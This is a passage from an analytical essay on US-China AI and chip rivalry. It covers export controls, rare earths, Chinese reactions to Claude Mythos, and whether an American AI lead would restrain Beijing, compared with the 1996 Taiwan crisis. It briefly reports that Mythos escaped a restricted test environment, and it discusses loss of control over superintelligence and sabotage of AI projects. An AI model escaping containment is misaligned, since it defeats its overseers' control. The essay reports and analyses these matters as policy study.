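| November 2026 | Licences for advanced chips sent to five countries where Chinese firms rent computing power | Protest, but the suspension of the mineral ban extended |

The Chinese state has spent heavily on its own chip industry. In May 2024 it set up the third round of its main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two rounds together. China's output of chips of all kinds rose from about 324 billion in 2022 to 451 billion in 2024. Most of these are simple chips for cars, appliances and phones, so the total is a poor measure of progress in AI.

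Huawei, the telecommunications company that leads China's AI chip effort, was still far behind Nvidia in 2025. An American official told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI computing power was about 5 percent of Nvidia's and would fall to 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire supports strict export controls, and such estimates depend on guesses about how many usable chips Chinese factories produce.

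Much of China's effort to make its own chips relied on foreign suppliers. China spent about $28 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and nearly $50 billion in 2024. A large share went to American, Dutch and Japanese companies, partly because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next export controls. Analysts who took apart Huawei's Ascend AI processors found components that TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, had made for another customer.

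Chinese AI models improved during the same years, also partly on American hardware. DeepSeek, whose R1 model unsettled American investors in January 2025, said it had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington banned its export to China a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. This suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers, though scarcity may also have pushed them to use their chips more efficiently.

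China also got around the controls by renting chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On 16 November 2026, Washington announced a rule to restrict this route. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Its effect will depend on enforcement, which has been weak before.

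### Did the controls cause the mobilization?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own products. Asia Times (2026) describes a similar consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Both have an interest in saying so, because Nvidia wants to sell chips and Beijing wants the controls lifted.

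Gregory Allen of CSIS disputes the claim, noting that China set out to replace American chip technology long before 2022. The evidence on government policy supports him. China created the Big Fund in 2014 and set targets for domestic chips in its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015. In July 2022, three months before the controls, analysts found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was already making chips described as 7-nanometre, a generation it was not supposed to have reached.

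The state's programme began before the October 2022 rules, and earlier American penalties probably sped it up. In April 2018 Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from American parts, and the company almost collapsed within weeks. The United States restricted sales to Huawei a year later. After the ZTE case, Xi spoke more insistently about "core technologies" that China could not buy or beg for.

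Huang's argument fits the behaviour of private firms better. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies bought Nvidia chips because they were better and came with familiar software, and Chinese factories preferred proven foreign equipment. The state could not easily pay them to use worse local products. The controls left these buyers with few alternatives to Huawei and local equipment makers, and serving customers is a large part of how chip companies improve.

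Relaxing American export controls has not revived Chinese orders for advanced chips. The H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence in late 2026, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying there had been a "paucity of orders" while China built its own chip industry. He thought China was probably many years behind. The Chinese government had helped to keep orders low. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Chinese leaders evidently thought any American government could reimpose the controls.

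### Rare earths as counter-pressure

Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, which go into electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. In 2024 China mined 61 percent of the world's key rare earths and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by S&P Global (2026). The refining share matters more, since ore mined elsewhere usually has to pass through Chinese plants. China also produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radars and some chips.

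China restricted these minerals for different reasons. It banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States in December 2024 in direct response to new American chip controls. It began requiring licences for rare-earth exports in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). The licensing rules did more damage than the ban, because American and European carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. In October 2025, days after Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced rules that covered even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

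At the end of that month, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a one-year truce. Washington lowered some tariffs and suspended the subsidiaries rule, and Beijing suspended its October controls and the ban on the three other minerals. This is the clearest case so far of China forcing the United States to loosen a technology restriction, though the main controls on advanced chips remained.

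China also kept the April licensing system. After the two leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said China would address American shortages, but the Chinese commerce ministry's summary did not mention rare earths. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* suggests that Beijing wanted to keep its freedom in how it carried out the promise. The governments were still working on the problem in September. HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, a repost of a CNN report, cites a CSIS finding that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States remained about 75 percent below their level before the controls.

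China's controls on mineral exports have in turn pushed America to build up its own supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New refineries take years to build, so China's leverage will last for some time, but each use of it gives other countries more reason to pay for alternatives.

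### Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, and had escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave a limited version to about a dozen named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their own software first.

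No Chinese organisation was on the list of partners. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated early Chinese reactions, found "slightly-grudging esteem" in the technology press and little doubt about the model's abilities. Some writers defended Anthropic's caution. Others worried that if the partners found flaws in software that everyone uses, China would have to wait for the repairs and could be attacked through those flaws in the meantime.

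Chinese firms and universities responded quickly. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reported in June that security companies and leading state universities were building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and training specialists to counter attacks of this kind. It described both defensive and offensive work. Germany's top cybersecurity official, Claudia Plattner, had already warned legislators in Berlin that Chinese companies might be close to similar models. According to Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos*, she reasoned that several of them had stopped updating models they used to publish openly and might be continuing the work in private. This is weak evidence, because companies also stop publishing models for commercial reasons.

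NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, based on unnamed sources, reports that by August officials in Beijing also feared that models like Mythos could become offensive weapons, and asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. They had drawn up possible responses, such as sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to China's own blacklist. They were keeping these in reserve in case Washington acted against Chinese AI firms, and wanted a good atmosphere for Xi's visit to the United States in September.

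The most authoritative public statement came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main intelligence agency. Writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that put critical infrastructure at risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen placed the threat to the party's political security first, writing that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition to the party.

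Chen was writing to persuade Chinese officials and companies to take security more seriously, so he had reason to make the danger sound serious. His article does not suggest that China should act more cautiously abroad because of American models. In early November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, the PLA held its largest maritime exercise of the year around Taiwan.

### How far behind Chinese models are

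Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of general ability. To measure China's lag, it takes a Chinese model's score and finds when an American model first reached it. In January 2026 it put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. It had earlier found that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. This lag is shorter partly because American companies, especially Meta, published strong open models in 2023 and 2024.

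The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models on hacking and other dangerous skills, estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that they trailed American models most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

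All these figures predate Mythos. Since then Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has released a system said to rival some of the best American models, and Bessent responded by suggesting sanctions on developers found to have stolen American intellectual property. In October 2026 McGuire said that the United States was still ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

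A lag in months can also hide how large the difference in capability is. If the longest hacking task that models can complete doubles in length every eight months, a country eight months behind has models that can complete tasks half as long as its rival's models can. If the length doubles every four months, the same lag limits its models to tasks a quarter as long.

None of these comparisons measures military power. They cover models that companies have released or lent to testers, but not those that either country's armed forces have adapted or kept secret. A missile's seeker or a drone's navigation system runs on small, rugged chips and depends on military data that no public test includes. Cyberattacks also require people who know what to damage and access to the target's networks. The Volt Typhoon hackers got into American energy and water systems years before Mythos existed, and a lead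 in finding new software flaws would not by itself remove intruders already inside.

Open models narrow any military gap further because an army can download them. DeepSeek appears in PLA tenders, which shows the PLA doing this with a Chinese model. The number of chips could still matter, since running thousands of agents at once takes far more computing power than running one. If McGuire's estimates for Huawei are about right, the United States had a much larger lead in computing power than the model scores suggest.

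### What Beijing conceded

Washington asked for talks on AI, and China agreed. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. The Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week Xi and Trump had agreed to the channel and a regular dialogue. The White House called the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

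It was a small concession. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not settle which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. China may also gain more from the channel than it gives, because the two recent cases VOA mentions, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face and a breach of an Australian health portal, both involved agents built on OpenAI's models.

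Bessent claimed a second concession after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI. Neither side included this in a written statement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying only that AI should always remain under human control, without referring to the military. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower and firmer agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

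China also held back its retaliation for the new chip rule. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated the understandings between the two presidents. But on 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which was due to end three days later. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, like the rest of the truce. Dennis Wilder, who had led the intelligence task force on Taiwan in 1996, thought Beijing might have announced the extension early to send Trump a message. Trump had just pressed Nvidia to bring back Huang, a strong supporter of chip sales to China, after Huang's resignation.

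An American lead in AI is only one possible reason for this patience. Xi also wants stable relations with Washington for the 2027 party congress. The Chinese researchers quoted by The Straits Times do not mention an American lead in AI. Zhou Mi of the commerce ministry's research institute said Beijing was waiting to see what Washington wanted to do and still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but still had a "re-escalation switch" if Washington went further.

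The concessions are easy to reverse, and China accepted no limit on its chip factories, its AI models or the PLA's purchases of AI. Washington does not seem to have asked for one. Bessent had said in New York on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next session.

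## Whether an AI advantage would bring the same mix of restraint and buildup

By late 2026 Beijing had answered American leads in chips and AI models by building up its own industry and making a few concessions that it could easily withdraw. A much larger lead might have a different effect. The United States could gain AI-enabled overmatch, meaning overmatch that rests on better AI, for example in cyber operations, intelligence, autonomous weapons or weapons research. It is tempting to expect China to react as the usual account says it reacted to the carriers, with caution at first and a long buildup afterwards. That expectation depends on four premises:

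1. Chinese leaders would recognise the advantage.
2. They would believe that the United States would use it in a war over Taiwan.
3. They would hold back for the present because of it.
4. They would expect to close the gap later.

The first two premises held by the end of March 1996. The evidence for the third is thin, mainly two missile tests that China apparently canceled. The fourth was easy to take for granted because China's economy was growing fast and the country was buying modern weapons from Russia. This is also the premise that AI makes most uncertain.

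### Seeing the advantage

The PLA could not locate the *Independence* in March 1996, but Chinese leaders could read about the ship in the newspapers, and they knew from the Gulf War what American aircraft could do. Deploying the carrier openly did not make it less effective, and the Navy could have sent it back the next year.

A lead in AI consists mostly of software, data, chips and skilled people. Test scores show how capable the released models are, but not what the armed forces have built from them. Demonstrating a capability can also destroy it, because the other side learns what to fix. If American operators showed that they could shut down a Chinese port's computers, Chinese engineers would look for the flaw and repair it. Washington would have to choose between keeping a capability secret, which cannot make Beijing cautious, and disclosing it, which would use up part of the advantage.

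Anthropic partly avoided this choice in April 2026, when it announced what Claude Mythos could do but did not release the model to the public. China's minister of state security took the announcement seriously, but he could learn from it only what kind of attack had become possible, not whether the American armed forces had prepared one against Chinese systems.

Much of the literature concerns a larger step, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views of the danger. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how advanced their rivals are or what they intend. She thinks a fast and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself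 is the danger, because competing companies and countries neglect safety and security. Kreps's point bears more directly on the comparison with 1996. Before the carriers sailed, Beijing misjudged American will but had a fair idea of American strength, whereas with AI it could misjudge both.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries pursue it, one is about to reach it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. The phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. Chinese leaders would then have no equivalent of 10 March 1996, when they could watch Christopher announce a carrier group deployment on television.

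Beijing could also believe in an American AI advantage that did not exist. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong. In 1996, Chinese analysts could count American carriers and knew roughly what each could do. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models sound powerful, and their boldest claims reach governments. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre, also of RAND, told US senators that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". A Chinese leader who believed an American laboratory could produce such a weapon would have less reason to be patient than Jiang Zemin had in 1996.

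### Believing that Washington would use it

The carriers convinced Chinese officers of American will because the president had publicly put ships near a possible war. A better AI model would not show the same commitment, because the United States could run it whether or not the president meant to defend Taiwan. Beijing would have to judge American intentions from other evidence, such as arms sales and warship transits. By November 2026, Trump was holding back a large arms package as a bargaining chip.

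Nobody doubted that Washington could control and use the Navy, but Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might question whether it could do the same with AGI that a private American company had developed.

CNAS similarly argues that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, and that AGI would have to do particular jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. It lists five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects that follow from the others. Only new military capabilities resemble the American advantage of 1996. If the American armed forces could not use better models to improve, say, missile defence or the search for submarines, the military balance near Taiwan would hardly change.

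Nuclear weapons limit what any lead could achieve. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would give no country a reliable way to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. Such operations are extremely complex, and no one can test them under real conditions. The opponent could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a state with a huge AI-driven advantage in conventional forces could therefore not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

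Under Fearon's argument, American AI could still matter in a war over Taiwan, because defending the island would not require invading China. Similarly, American carriers mattered in 1996 even though China already had missiles that could reach American cities. The argument therefore suggests that the second premise is more plausible for a war over Taiwan than for a general American attempt to dictate terms to Beijing.

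### Force from a weakening position

The third premise, that China would hold back, conflicts with much of China's record. Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, examined China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949. China used force in six of them, sixteen times in all, and offered concessions in seventeen. It mostly used force when its position in a dispute was getting worse.

In Fravel's account, a country's bargaining power depends on how much of the disputed land it holds and how well its forces can operate over the whole disputed area. When an opponent strengthens its position, the declining side may conclude that fighting now is better than accepting a weaker position later. It can seize land, or use limited force to show that it will defend its claim. Countries that hold little of the land are the most sensitive to further decline, and China controls none of the main island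 of Taiwan.

In July 1954, as Washington was sending Taiwan more fighter aircraft, Mao told the Politburo that China had to find a way to prevent a US-Taiwan defence treaty, and China then shelled Jinmen. Before the 1958 bombardment, Beijing had learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-capable Matador missiles on Taiwan, and American diplomats had downgraded their talks with China. In the early 1990s, Taiwanese support for independence rose from 8 percent to 27 percent in five years, while Washington sold Taiwan the F-16s and then gave Lee his visa.

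China thus fired the missiles of 1995 and 1996 in response to a weakening position, even though the United States was far stronger. If an American lead in AI made Taiwan much harder to attack, or encouraged its leaders to move towards independence, Beijing would again see its position weakening. Fravel's evidence suggests that this would make China more likely to use force.

His averted crises show what has worked. In 1962 Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, began preparing to attack the mainland during its famine, and China moved five divisions to the coast. On 23 June an American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart in Warsaw that Washington had no intention of supporting an attack, and no fighting followed. In August 2002 Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of "one country on each side" of the strait. Within days American officials, including one in Beijing, repeated the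 one-China policy, and China limited itself to angry statements. The United States was much stronger than China both times, but it also made clear that it would not back Taiwan's leaders. This suggests that an AI lead would restrain Beijing more reliably if Washington also reassured it about Taiwanese independence.

Fravel's study is limited in what it can predict because it covers only the years to 2005 and includes only a few crises over Taiwan. He calls 1995–96 a borderline case because the PLA never fought Taiwanese forces. He also measures bargaining power within a particular dispute rather than a country's overall rank in the world, so his theory would not cover a general American lead in AI that made no difference around Taiwan.

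### Copying a model and copying a fighter

How easily China could catch up matters for the fourth premise. Many scholars have assumed that a latecomer has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can use the leader's research without paying for it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) disputes this for modern weapons, arguing that they have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money, even with global trade and cyber espionage. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to build fighters that rival the best American ones.

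Much of the necessary skill exists only in the habits of experienced engineers and organisations. "What cannot be written down can hardly be stolen," wrote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, whom the Gillis quoted in a War on the Rocks article about drones.

However, China built missiles and sensors that could threaten the carriers from land, so it did not need to copy them. The Diplomat (2019) raised a similar objection to the Gillis' argument, noting that much of the military technology that spreads between countries, such as cruise missiles, is easier to master than a stealth fighter. China's ability to find a cheaper answer was therefore enough to satisfy the fourth premise in 1996.

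A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so a thief who copied the file would have the same model, whereas a thief who copied a fleet's plans would still have to build the ships. Lawfare argued that AI capabilities would therefore spread even faster than advanced weapons did in the past, and that a temporary lead would bring only minimal rewards. A company can also train its own model on a rival model's answers, a method called distillation.

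To use a stolen model in war, China would still have to run it on scarce chips, combine it with its own sonar recordings or radar data, and teach commanders when to trust it. These skills are closer to what the Gillis describe. A lead in models might therefore last months, while a lead in using them in war might last years. The stolen model would also become outdated unless China kept stealing newer ones.

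CNAS's report recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which shows how natural copying seems to strategists on either side.

Specialists still disagree about how long catching up would take. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on a Turkish website, contrasts those who expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly with those who expect imitation to become slower and more expensive. It also describes a disagreement over whether China is trying to win at the frontier or is concentrating on using existing technology and reproducing American advances.

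### Leads that shrink and leads that grow

How long a lead lasts depends on how far behind the follower starts and how fast it moves. If China starts seven months behind, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap since 2023, and copies every American advance after that delay, it stays seven months behind. If China instead has to make every advance itself and moves at 70 percent of American speed, it makes 16.8 months' worth of progress in two years while the United States makes 24, and the gap grows to 14.2 months. China would then need about 20 more months to reach the level the United States had already reached. If American AI systems also sped up American research, the gap would grow faster still.

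The 70 percent figure is only an illustration, but it shows why two people can agree on today's gap and disagree about whether waiting is safe. After 1996, Chinese leaders could reasonably expect their position to improve each year, which made it easy to follow Hu Jintao's advice not to be afraid to wait. If they expected an American AI lead to widen by itself, following that advice would mean accepting a worse position every year.

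A very short lead would not produce the 1996 pattern either. If Beijing expected to catch up within months, it would have little reason to change its Taiwan policy in the meantime, and Washington might be the one in a hurry to act. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a preventive war over AGI, in which a state fights now to avoid being weaker later, is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1964 and decided against it, and it could face a similar decision over Chinese data centres.

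In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either country will face such a moment. He expects progress to come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Discoveries would still need checking, and factories would still need time to make new products. If he is right, China would always be catching up in some fields while falling behind in others, and it could tolerate waiting. He notes that most reports on Chinese officials' views find no sign that they expect a sudden and profound disadvantage. Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

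### Four situations

The table below combines two of the disagreements above, about whether Beijing can see the advantage and whether it could close the gap within a time it finds tolerable. No author named here proposed it in this form.

| | Gap closable | Gap not closable |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage visible** | Restraint for the present and a long buildup, as in the usual account of 1996 | Submission to American terms, sabotage of American AI projects, or an early attack |
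| **Advantage hidden** | Testing, through exercises, cyber intrusions and espionage, alongside an ordinary buildup | Testing that meets an unexpectedly strong response, or sabotage if Beijing suspects a hidden lead |

Until March 1996, China arguably knew that the US Navy was strong but not whether Washington would use it, so it tested Washington's willingness. The US carrier deployments that month showed China that Washington would.

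Other cases fit less well. In 1958 American nuclear superiority was obvious and China was already working on its own bomb, yet Mao shelled Jinmen instead of waiting. A leader's appetite for risk can therefore outweigh both conditions. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Japanese leaders could see American industrial power and did not expect to match it, which puts them in the upper right cell. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

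The upper right cell holds three very different outcomes: sabotage, submission and early attack. Which one China chooses could decide whether there is a war. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes four variables from RAND's work on preventive attack: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. By this reasoning, sabotage appeals to a government that can slow its rival without losing much itself. Submission requires American terms that Beijing could accept. Chinese leaders might consider an early attack if they believed that the United States would use its power against them in any case.

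Clark concluded that much depends on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI. If they expect it to spread slowly, like an ordinary technology, they feel less pressure to act.

American AI depends on Taiwan in a way that the American carriers of 1996 did not, because TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips there. Mueller includes chip factories among the possible targets of a preventive attack, and notes that in a war over Taiwan either side might attack the other's AI industry. A blockade or invasion would directly hurt the American lead, though it would also cut China off from factories it would like to control.

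### The case for seeking a lead

Two 2024 essays argued that the United States and its allies should try to reach something like the upper right cell, where China would see that it could not catch up. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its advantage, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to resist. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991".

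Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military argument in *Situational Awareness*. He compared the advantage from superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, with the technological lead that decided the Gulf War. If superintelligence compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, he argued, a lead of only a year or two could be as decisive. He proposed that once the United States was clearly winning, it should offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence. He hoped the offer would also avert a last-minute Chinese attempt at sabotage.

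Both men combined threats with rewards, as Washington did after March 1996. But the Gulf War, also in 1991, led the PLA to change its strategy instead of accepting American superiority.

Submission would also depend on whether Beijing trusted the American offer. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, that governments can abandon agreements, and that rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. After the 1996 crisis, the United States took more than two years to give its assurances on Taiwan publicly, in Clinton's remarks in Shanghai. A one-year AI lead would leave little time for a similar process.

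Amodei's emphasis has since changed. In January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he still argued that strict chip controls could leave only the United States and its allies with the best models, and that a temporary lead might become lasting because AI systems could help build better ones. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Such cooperation would presumably have to include China, which is hard to combine with isolating it until it accepts terms. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund named after his essay, which suggests he still expects AI to grow quickly but doesn't show whether he still expects Beijing to take a deal.

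### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

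According to the AI Safety Newsletter, a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals are worse off either way, so they have reason to threaten or attack the project, and the threat alone might be enough to stop it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the possible means as cyberattacks on data centres or even military strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure behind them.

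In 1996 the American carriers already existed, and China spent years afterwards finding a way to threaten them. MAIM would reverse this order. China would act before the American advantage was complete, because afterwards it might be too late.

Mazarr objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. In his view, a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it, and each side would have to watch the other with something close to paranoia. He adds that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

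The objection about targets is strong against missile strikes but weaker against quieter methods. Mueller points out that a government may think it can sabotage a laboratory or bribe its staff without anyone proving who did it, although attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage. Threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter a country that is losing the race, since it would accept damage to its own smaller AI industry in exchange for damaging a larger one.

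*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to such critics that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, Washington must plan for sabotage whether or not it likes the idea.

China may also prefer other methods. Mueller suggests that Beijing might let the Americans reach AGI first and use espionage to follow quickly, believing it would be better at applying the technology. Preventive attacks would undermine that plan. NIPP, a Virginia think tank, suspects that China would use diplomacy to slow everyone else down while it sped up, because it knows it is behind in models and hardware. The record to late 2026 fits these suggestions better than it fits MAIM, since China asked for little on AI and kept building. But that record is a weak test, because no American company had yet claimed the kind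 of lead MAIM describes.

### RAND's alternatives

Several RAND researchers want to make preventive attacks less attractive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race is dangerous when participants expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr would add a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence about that progress, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

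Protection and reassurance conflict, however. If China cannot damage a data centre, attacking it is pointless, but Beijing also loses one way of stopping a lead it fears. Mueller mentions the opposite policy of deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable to reassure rivals, and notes that no country can maximise both protection and reassurance. Washington's task was easier in 1996 because it could reassure Beijing about Taiwan's independence without giving up any ships.

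Game theory helps explain why expectations about the future matter. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its name from a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In the AI race, the selfish choice is to speed up. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. In general, players who expect to meet again can have reason to hold back, because each can later reward the other's restraint or punish its absence. After 1996 both governments expected to go on dealing with each other over Taiwan for decades. If Chinese leaders thought that AGI would settle the contest, they would have less reason to hold back now for the sake of future dealings.

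### The histories that AI strategists use

Writers on AI strategy have mostly used cases other than the 1995–96 crisis for comparison. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the nuclear balance, Mueller uses Japan in 1941, and Amodei and Aschenbrenner use 1991. NIPP compares China's interest in AI agreements with Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet arms control.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND study by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures. The name of one, "The New '90s", is the closest reference to the period of the crisis. In that future, according to geopolitic.ro (2025), centralised AGI development empowers the United States while others trail behind. In another, "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens US rivals, especially China.

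None of these arguments is known to rely on the deployment of two American carriers in March 1996, and it is unclear whether anyone has compared that episode with an AI advantage in detail. Fravel and Cunningham have studied the crisis closely, but Fravel was writing about territorial disputes and Cunningham about substitutes for nuclear threats. Both describe China acting while it was still far weaker than the United States, so their accounts would also fit poorly with the view of AI strategists who expect a lead to restrain China.
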